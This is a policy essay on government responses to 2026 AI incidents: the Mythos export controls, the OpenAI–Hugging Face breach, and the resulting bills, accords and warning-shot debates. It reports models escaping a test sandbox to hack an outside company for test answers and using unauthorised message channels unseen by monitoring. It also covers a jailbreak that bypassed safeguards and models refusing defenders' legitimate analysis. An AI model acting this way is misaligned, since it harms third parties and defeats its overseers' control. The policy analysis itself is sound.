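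These proposals varied widely in strictness. On 6 May Hassett said that companies should release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). A day later several competing drafts were still circulating, according to Mitchell's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026). People close to Silicon Valley pushed back.

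The order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than Hassett's idea. It told agencies to improve their own security and to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to their most powerful models for 30 days before release. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had until 1 August to decide which models the scheme would cover. They missed the deadline, or at least confirmed nothing in public, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

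Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the leading companies cooperated partly to avoid something harsher, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in early May to let the Commerce Department test their models. A voluntary scheme required little of the companies, so this outcome fits the earlier evidence that pressure most easily produces undemanding responses.

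In a letter of 13 May (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026), House members also asked the National Cyber Director to plan for the large number of software flaws that AI would uncover. On 4 June a Republican and a Democrat released a 269-page draft law that would require large developers to publish safety information and accept independent checks. It would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. In July Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI bill in 2026.

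### The export-control action

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department required one company, Anthropic, to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check every user's nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was still testing.

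According to Spencer Fane, the trigger was a finding by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards meant to prevent hacking. Anthropic's tests indicated that less capable models could produce the same results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

A more alarming explanation also circulated. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Mythos had needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". Paganini (2026) repeated this from The Economist in *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, and described it as unverified. If the account was accurate, security officials had a strong private reason to worry. But Warner spoke only a day before the shutdown, and nothing public shows that the tests led to it.

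Bad relations between Anthropic and the government may also have played a part. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspected that passing the government's review depended as much on good relations as on safety standards. But OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole reason.

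The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the Amazon technique. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models and to report malicious activity. These promises were formally voluntary, but they were harder to abandon than ordinary ones because the department reserved the right to reimpose controls if the company broke them.

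The department could act quickly because Congress had already given it the power, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after Three Mile Island. It did not write a standard for the rest of the industry, although the commission had done so. Democratic senators later demanded to know the administration's criteria and legal authority, and they warned about decisions that are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", as quoted by CyberScoop.

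### Was the danger overstated?

From the start, some sceptics called Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos fearmongering or marketing, as The New York Times' *Bessent and Powell’s A.I. Anxiety* noted. They reasoned that a company gains from a reputation for building uniquely powerful technology. Some software developers accepted that the model was powerful but argued that the world would be safer if every defender could use it, not just the partners Anthropic had chosen.

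The model's ability was real, since the maintainers of several widely used programs confirmed and repaired flaws it had found. This does not show whether attackers would have done great damage with it, or whether the June bypass made things worse. The executives' letter concerned only the bypass. In one respect, the government did not act as if there were an emergency. Its main cyber-defence agency still had no access to Mythos two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials may have been less worried than they sounded, but Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, offered a simpler explanation in The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026): "The administration was not prepared to deal with this."

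The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed the Mexican breaches as actual harm in its AI incident monitor and noted that Mythos had not yet harmed anyone. The US government responded far more strongly to Mythos. But Mythos was also a more capable model and threatened American systems, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test whether harm or a warning prompts a stronger response. Mythos was also easier to act on, because officials could hold back one model from one American company, whereas the earlier attackers had used products already on sale. The espionage campaign may also have made officials more willing to believe Anthropic in the spring.

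If private briefings mattered most, the government depends on companies being willing to give them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warned that the shutdown could make companies less willing. An executive whose next model shows signs of helping people make biological weapons might now hesitate to tell the government, and no mechanism would force the company to do so.

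## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and what governments did

On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had done it. The company had been testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it never meant to release, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. Without any human telling them to, the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

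Nobody was hurt, so the breach was close to a pure warning shot, like Three Mile Island. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, recalled that some AI security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and asked whether the breach was that event. By early December it had contributed to inquiries, several bills and a written promise from the largest American AI companies, but Congress had not passed a law.

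### The American record

The table sorts the main American responses by level.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced |
| 3 August | A House subcommittee and fifteen state attorneys general sent letters | Inquiry |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a safety accord at the White House | Voluntary commitment |
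| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI | Inquiry, under existing legal powers |
| 3 December | The White House and the six companies agreed on deadlines for the accord | Voluntary commitment |
| Early December | A senator introduced a licensing bill, and House members released a draft of another strict bill | Bill introduced |

Senator Josh Hawley also held a hearing and proposed a liability bill. By mid-September he and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

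The FTC's subpoenas put more legal pressure on the companies than anything else in the table. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards as part of an investigation into possible consumer-protection violations. The FTC had opened the investigation during the summer, so the breach may have prompted it or only added to it.

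### Two bills in two days

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical means to slow down, suspend or shut off their most advanced models, and to report serious safety incidents. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Lieu's office. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

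The FRONTIER Act was broader. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger companies would also need an annual independent audit. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. In return, the bill would override some state laws on the same subjects.

Most of the FRONTIER Act was already seven weeks old when both bills appeared, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the response was not as fast as it looks. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, noted that the bill was drawn from the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released that 269-page draft on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported at the time.

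The June draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident. The July bill shortened that deadline and added a power to suspend a model. Staff could have changed the deadline overnight, but a suspension procedure with time limits and an expedited hearing takes longer to write. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models explains that procedure better than the breach does. The bill would have made it the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk, which would have limited the administration as well as the companies.

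Late July is also the last chance to introduce a bill before the long summer recess. In the statement quoted by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte gave general reasons for the bill, such as the speed of AI progress and the need to protect American innovation. The breach can't have produced the bill, though it may have brought its introduction forward by days or weeks.

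The breach's influence is easier to see a month later, when Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, asked for new language on keeping models contained during testing and for a committee session in September to amend the bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, linked both requests directly to the breach.

The Kill Switch Act is harder to judge. The bill includes thresholds for revenue and computing costs, so at least part of it was probably drafted before 21 July, but its sponsors used the breach to promote it. On 6 August Lieu said Congress needed to pass it that year because advanced models were already hacking companies without authorisation (Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

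None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Most of the gun bills that state legislators introduced after mass shootings had also stalled.

### What the states had already settled

Three states have binding rules for frontier developers, two of which take effect in January 2027. Legislators had settled the text of all three laws before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the laws were not a response to it.

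| Law | When the governor signed it | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

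The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Only the Illinois signature is close to the breach in time. But two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors already included Illinois's SB 315 in their list of state laws that their bill would override, so the news could at most have affected the governor's decision to sign.

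The three laws also turned out to fit the breach badly. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether any of them would have obliged OpenAI to report it, and concluded that the answer was arguably no. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words and list four kinds. Three of the four require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

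- The model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the breach arguably met the second condition. Meeting the first depends on whether breaking the rules of a test counts as deceiving the people who set it. Arnold and Llerena thought the third would be the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was small. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to give little more than a date and a brief summary.

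A regulator could read the fourth category more broadly. OpenAI's fuller account in August would support that reading, because it described models passing messages through channels they were not supposed to use. Still, the best-known AI incident of the year was a borderline case under the laws legislators had written for such incidents. They had pictured a disaster with casualties, but a near miss came first. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with this problem by making any loss of control over a model reportable, whether or not it caused harm.

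### Why this breach drew attention

The hacker who broke into Mexican government agencies the previous winter had done more obvious damage, but few politicians responded. The July breach made a better story. AI models carried it out without anyone directing them to, their purpose (cheating on a test) was easy to understand, and for five days nobody outside OpenAI knew where the intrusion had come from. Hugging Face was also willing to talk about it, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done all this on their own.

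The breach was also harder to dismiss than earlier warnings. Researchers had reported many cases of AI models cheating on tests, but sceptics could call those artificial. Arnold and Llerena observed that this time the models had done real harm to a company with no part in the test. Peter Wallich, a policy expert who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that people had until recently dismissed such behaviour as science fiction.

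OpenAI did a lot to make the breach look important. Its first announcement stressed the "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" involved, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it marked "an important moment for AI safety". Executives elsewhere demanded more details, which OpenAI released gradually, in updates on 28 and 29 July and a technical report on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. Anthropic had also published a report when Chinese hackers used Claude, but the culprits then were foreign spies, whereas OpenAI was describing the behaviour of its own product.

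Officials in Washington were also more receptive than a year earlier. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, doubted that the breach would lead to regulation on its own, but said that American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments", including Mythos. As Bahador would have expected, the breach helped people in government who were already worried.

### A powerful machine or a careless company

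In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued that OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement, because it presented a failure of the company's own controls as the work of a system so capable that it had hacked a real business by accident. She did not think OpenAI had staged anything, but she thought that critics who took its description at face value were helping to sell the product. The technology historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of criticism "criti-hype".

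Klonick worried that legislators who accepted that description, of a machine too powerful for its makers, would see an off switch as the answer. In her view the problem was more ordinary. A company had turned off its own safeguards, built a faulty test environment and exposed an outsider to harm, and no law clearly made it liable or required it to tell anyone. She wanted mandatory incident reports, audits of testing practices, security standards and liability rules. She also warned that a bad rule is hard to remove once companies have adapted to it, citing website cookie notices as an example.

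OpenAI's August report supports her point about the switch. The models were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until 19 July, and a shutdown order is no use until someone knows there is a problem. The report also shows that people inside the company had missed a warning. In late May, a team had seen models exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Something similar had happened at Davis-Besse two years before Three Mile Island.

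However, the report is evidence against Klonick's conclusion that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". By OpenAI's account, the models found several previously unknown security flaws in its own systems and in Hugging Face's, and shared what they learned. Better security would have helped, but the escape also depended on the models' ability, and other developers will soon have models with similar abilities.

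Congress also took up more of her list than she expected. Incident reports and outside audits were central to the FRONTIER Act, and even the Kill Switch Act included a duty to report. The framing seems to have had more influence on which bill got the memorable name than on the overall content of the proposals.

### The argument from China

Some people drew the opposite lesson from the breach. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, leading American models kept refusing to help, because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. Delangue told Kahn and Forlini that defenders needed open models without such restrictions. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said US policy should support open American models that can compete with Chinese ones, so that companies and government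 agencies would not have to depend on China in an emergency.

This adds to a more general argument for restraint, that strict rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones caught up. That argument had already affected policy. According to Newsday (2026), Trump put off signing the voluntary testing order in the spring because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

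Hugging Face's difficulty was real, but it came from the way companies had set up their models. It isn't an argument against making developers report breaches or have their test environments inspected, and neither requirement would be much of a handicap in a race with China. It is a stronger argument against limits on releasing open models. Robert Trager of Oxford University thought governments would probably impose such limits anyway, but said that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them."

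### The "morally binding" accord

On 29 September, ten weeks after the breach, Trump announced an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which later documents list under its owner, SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026).

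The document was one page long. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that it called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It contained no dates, and a company could ignore it without breaking the law. Basu saw it as Washington's response to a series of safety failures, of which the July breach was only one.

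The administration had also been considering self-regulation before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Kahn and Forlini mention a Bloomberg report from the week before the disclosure that the White House was reviewing a plan for an industry-run standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

In September the accord looked much like what Gowing called a cosmetic response. Trump held a ceremony with the most famous people in the industry, but the companies took on no new legal duties. David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but told reporters that it was only "a start". The same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology and ordered the federal government to call it "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

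What followed fits the term less well. On 4 October Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry 2026, in *Trump unveils AI task force*). By the middle of the month it was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it agreed on deadlines with the six companies, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

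| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company rules for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

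The dates let outsiders check whether a company has kept its word. But the pledges include no deadline for the auditors' work, so a company could hire an auditor in December and still have no findings a year later. They also remain voluntary.

Voluntary schemes can work if a regulator backs them, as one did for the nuclear industry's safety institute. The AI task force has somewhat similar backing from the FTC, which is already investigating two of the signers, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could take a model offline. But neither agency has a published safety standard to enforce.

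The accord did little to relieve pressure for a law, if that was its purpose. Two of the strictest federal AI proposals so far came out in the same week as the deadlines. The accord began as a cosmetic response and by December was becoming a weak form of self-regulation.

### The bills in December

By autumn, nobody could have separated the effects of the July breach from those of later events. An Anthropic researcher gave a public warning in September. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and Anthropic had described cases of its own.

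Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, with control from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests. But it judged that the industry's campaign groups had done badly, that groups favouring safety rules had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

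The bills under consideration a month later were tougher than those of July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them, listed in the last three rows of the table.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the government order a dangerous model shut down | Introduced in July; not law |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Require incident reports and audits; override some state laws | Introduced in July; not law |
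| FRONTIER Act, revised | Create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but set no binding safety standards | Trahan's version, without Obernolte's formal support |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Place government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards and let regulators limit the pace of development | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

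In July the FRONTIER Act offered the industry relief from state rules in exchange for federal ones. In December none of the three newer bills would override a stronger state law, and all three would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim, who plainly favours such laws, called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had Republican and Democratic sponsors, but the shift to a stronger version lost Obernolte's support, and Trahan was still trying to win him back. After Three Mile Island, Congress likewise approved higher fines easily but rejected a halt to construction. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once.

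These bills have little time left, because any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new Democratic majorities will still need Trump's signature, or enough Republicans to override a veto. Committees were also fighting over which of them should write the law, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). In September, Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed a special Senate committee on AI, partly to avoid these disputes.

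### Australia, Paris and the United Nations

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By November the government was planning stricter rules but had not adopted them.

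An AI agent's intrusion into a national health system had no political effect in Australia for three months because no politician there knew about it. The delay also became a large part of the grievance. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach within two days of its first alarm and earned some praise for cooperating. A government that learns of a breach three months late has a reason to demand mandatory reporting, even if the damage was small.

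Other governments responded together and more mildly. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. In that respect it is weaker than the White House accord had become by December, although it commits governments as well as companies.

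Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot impose one, and neither the United States nor China had signed even the Paris text.

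## How far the evidence carries over to AI, with a worked estimate

Most research on the CNN effect concerns leaders deciding whether to help people in another country. An AI failure is more likely to harm people at home, and a binding rule for the companies responsible will usually need a vote in Congress. Some differences between the two situations make a rule more likely than the foreign cases suggest, but a larger number make it less likely.

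### Seven differences

| | Distant famine or war | AI failure | Effect on the chance of a binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Foreigners, who have no vote | Often voters and their children | Raises it |
| Who decides | A president, using powers the office already has | Usually Congress and the president together | Lowers it |
| Organised industry | None with much to lose | Rich companies that lobby | Lowers it, unless the companies want a rule |
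| Foreign rivalry | Rarely a reason to withhold food | Fear that China will overtake America | Lowers it |
| Blame | Matters little for relief | Developer, user, hacker or careless victim | Lowers it |
| Pictures | Starving children | Often only computer logs | Lowers it |
| Repetition | Crises years apart, in different places | Similar failures at several companies within months | Raises it, until people get used to the failures |

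Advocates of regulation benefit most when the victims are American, because bereaved parents can vote and testify in Congress. But mass shootings also kill Americans, and most have not led to stricter laws.

The AI industry's opposition to rules has become less uniform. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI urged congressional offices to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation" and publicly called for mandatory national requirements. A company that asks for a law may still hope to weaken it, but it can't easily campaign against having one. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, also reports that pro-AI campaign groups got almost nothing for their money in the midterms.

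Rivalry with China could become less of an obstacle if the two governments agreed on limits. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (August 2026) said that Trump was due to host President Xi Jinping in September for a summit on AI risk, but a planned summit is very weak evidence that either country would accept limits.

Blame matters more for rules than for relief, because a government can feed hungry people without deciding who caused the famine, but has to decide whose behaviour a rule should change. After the July breach, CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) stressed that no human had directed the intrusion. Branch (2026), who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, instead listed OpenAI's own choices in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. Branch's account better supports a rule for developers.

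Some AI faults are easy to show in pictures. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two tall images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's software cropped both to show McConnell. Thousands of people saw the result, and many repeated the test with other faces, including characters from *The Simpsons*. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, argues that the format worked because anyone could copy it and the result looked like proof. Twitter soon dropped the software. The harm was slight compared with the theft of Mexican tax records, which nobody could photograph. But Twitter made the change itself, at little cost, so the case doesn't show that pictures lead to legislation.

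Repetition makes it harder to dismiss a failure as a fluke. In July Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Kahn and Forlini that there were now "enough data points" to show where the technology was heading. But according to Newton's column, social media companies had one scandal after another from 2016 on, and Congress never passed meaningful regulation, which left the subject mostly to judges and juries.

### The case against warning shots

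The best-known sceptical argument comes from Nate Soares, who was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalled telling fellow activists in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. COVID-19 had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. If governments still would not ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, he saw no hope that they would coordinate on AI.

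Soares judged that the activists had achieved "approximately nothing" in the pandemic case, though he thought it should have been much easier than AI. Public money often paid for the research, and he believed only a handful of scientists really wanted it, whereas AI has enormous commercial forces behind it.

His point about commercial interests fits the evidence from nuclear power and guns, but the pandemic is a weaker example than it looks. Scientists and governments have never agreed on whether a laboratory caused it, so it was a disputed warning about laboratory research. In May 2025, after he wrote, President Trump also ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The pause was far short of a global ban and came more than five years after the pandemic began, but it suggests a slow response rather than none.

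Replies to the post included cases in which governments did act:

- the security measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001
- the repair of computers before the year 2000
- the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons
- the tracking of asteroids

The commenter who listed them thought much depended on whether a danger threatened decision makers personally, whether they had options ready and whether influential advisers supported action. These conditions fit the earlier cases well. For example, bankers and security officials felt threatened by Mythos, and regulators already had emergency planning distances when Three Mile Island melted down.

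Another reply defended Soares on the grounds that he considered advanced AI harder to control than anything governments had handled before, so a response as good as the one to the year 2000 problem would not be enough. The dispute is mainly about how strong a response safety requires. If it requires a worldwide halt, the record of the CNN effect gives no reason to think that one shocking event would bring it about. The record is more encouraging if incident reports and outside audits would help a good deal.

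Soares expected some readers to hope that sensible advisers would be more senior by the next shock, and he had some sympathy for this view. The history of Kosovo supports it. Albright could use the Racak massacre because she was already secretary of state. But advocates with access may still lack the influence to protect a policy from competing interests. One commenter described how advocates got $30 billion for pandemic preparedness into President Biden's spending plans and then lost it in negotiations.

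*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a related argument, that a shock affects only people who have prepared for it. Its writer reacted at once to ChatGPT, but only after years of thinking about what such a system would mean. According to the post, several earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. In a comment quoted under the post, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can alarm one person and look to another like a minor bug that a company can easily fix.

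Gwern's prediction that there would therefore be no warning shots now looks too strong. Within two weeks of the July breach, politicians of both parties had called it alarming. But they disagreed about what it proved, and bills with quite different remedies followed.

### The hopeful case

CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another Washington think tank, both called the July breach a warning shot. The IAPS memo, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026), explained that the breach went further than earlier cases because nobody had told the models to do it. Even when Mythos broke out of its test environment, a simulated user had told it to.

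Both groups wanted better incident reporting and wanted the government's voluntary testing scheme to cover models that companies use only internally. CNAS also asked for more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. That office had about $10 million a year, compared with roughly $88 million for its British counterpart.

These papers argue that Washington should act but don't predict that it will. Still, their proposals are modest, and earlier shocks have helped to pass similar ones. Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill for one of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June, almost four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach. By early December, Congress had still not made even incident reporting mandatory.

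Connor Leahy, a campaigner at the nonprofit Control AI, gave a more direct reason for hope. He told Kahn and Forlini that people he knew in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit", and he expected the breach to strengthen the position of intelligence chiefs who already wanted controls. Bahador's account of Kosovo supports this reasoning, but the Commerce Department's action in June shows that worried officials may restrict one company without writing a rule for all companies.

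The most promising congressional talks that autumn had a different cause. LaCasse reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began working on a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. People close to the talks thought the bill was the only realistic chance of a law before the midterms. Coxon couldn't point to a disaster, but he was a credible insider with a clear story. The breach may have made the senators more willing to listen to him, though LaCasse's report doesn't establish that.

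Hardly anyone had studied how to use a shock well. *Preparing for a warning shot* said that almost nobody was working on the problem, partly because early writers on AI safety had assumed that no clear warning would come. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) listed among its open research questions which historical warnings had led to effective change.

### Rules for the wrong accident

A shock can also lead to a rule that may not cover the shock itself. According to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*, the published draft of the AI Kill Switch Act generally covered only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's models had escaped during a test, so the government might not have been able to use the new power against the breach that helped advance the bill.

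California, New York and Illinois had more time to write their laws, but those laws are also poorly suited to the breach, so haste is not the only cause of such gaps. Legislators also tend to concentrate on the most recent accident.

A shock could also persuade a government that AI is so powerful that the government must have more of it. That government might then spend more on building advanced systems and treat safety as secondary.

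An expiry date is one remedy for badly drafted rules. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin recommend these "sunset clauses" in *Why is there no AI Safety Law in the United States?*, partly because legislators may agree more quickly to a law they know will lapse. They also propose laws that take effect automatically once a system crosses a set level of risk. Congress could then settle the details calmly before a crisis, although it would have to guess the right threshold.

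### A worked estimate

This estimate concerns whether the United States adopts a new binding national rule on frontier developers within twelve months of a widely covered AI incident. An incident is widely covered if it leads the national news for at least a day. A rule counts if Congress or a federal agency adopts it within the twelve months. The rule can take effect later, since most of the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months. State laws and orders against a single company don't count.

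A rule would normally need three things:

- **Sustained coverage.** News organisations keep reporting the incident for at least a month, and some of the coverage is critical.
- **An undecided government, given that coverage.** The president and congressional leaders have no firm, agreed policy against new rules.
- **Enactment, given both.** Congress or an agency adopts the rule within the year.

Multiplying the three chances gives the chance of a rule by this route. Each later chance assumes that the earlier events have happened, because the events are related. For example, heavy coverage can unsettle a government. All the inputs are judgements based on the cases, not measurements.

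| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained coverage | 40%: the Chinese espionage campaign made front pages and soon faded | 60%: Mythos, the Grok images and the July breach lasted longer | 80%: people die, or new details keep emerging |
| Undecided government, given coverage | 50%: Trump prefers voluntary promises and may hold to that | 70%: his advisers disagree, and his policy has already shifted | 85%: senior Republicans openly call for a law |
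| Enactment, given both | 10%: very few AI bills become law | 35%: several bills are ready, and Democrats will control Congress | 60%: serious harm brings Republican votes, or an agency issues a general rule |
| **Chance of a binding rule** | **2%** | **15%** | **41%** |

The middle estimate is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.147, or about 15 percent. The extremes are less likely than they seem, because they require all three inputs to be low or all three to be high.

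It is hard to say how firmly the government opposes regulation. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump was still against it. Two weeks later he obtained the companies' voluntary accord, and Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. But the action against Anthropic in June shows that the administration doesn't oppose every kind of control.

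The low figure for enactment reflects Congress's record. Khan and colleagues found 150 AI bills between 2017 and August 2025. Three of them (2 percent) passed, none about AI safety, and 89 stalled in committee. But the chance that at least one of several competing bills passes is higher than the chance for a single bill, and few of these bills followed a major incident.

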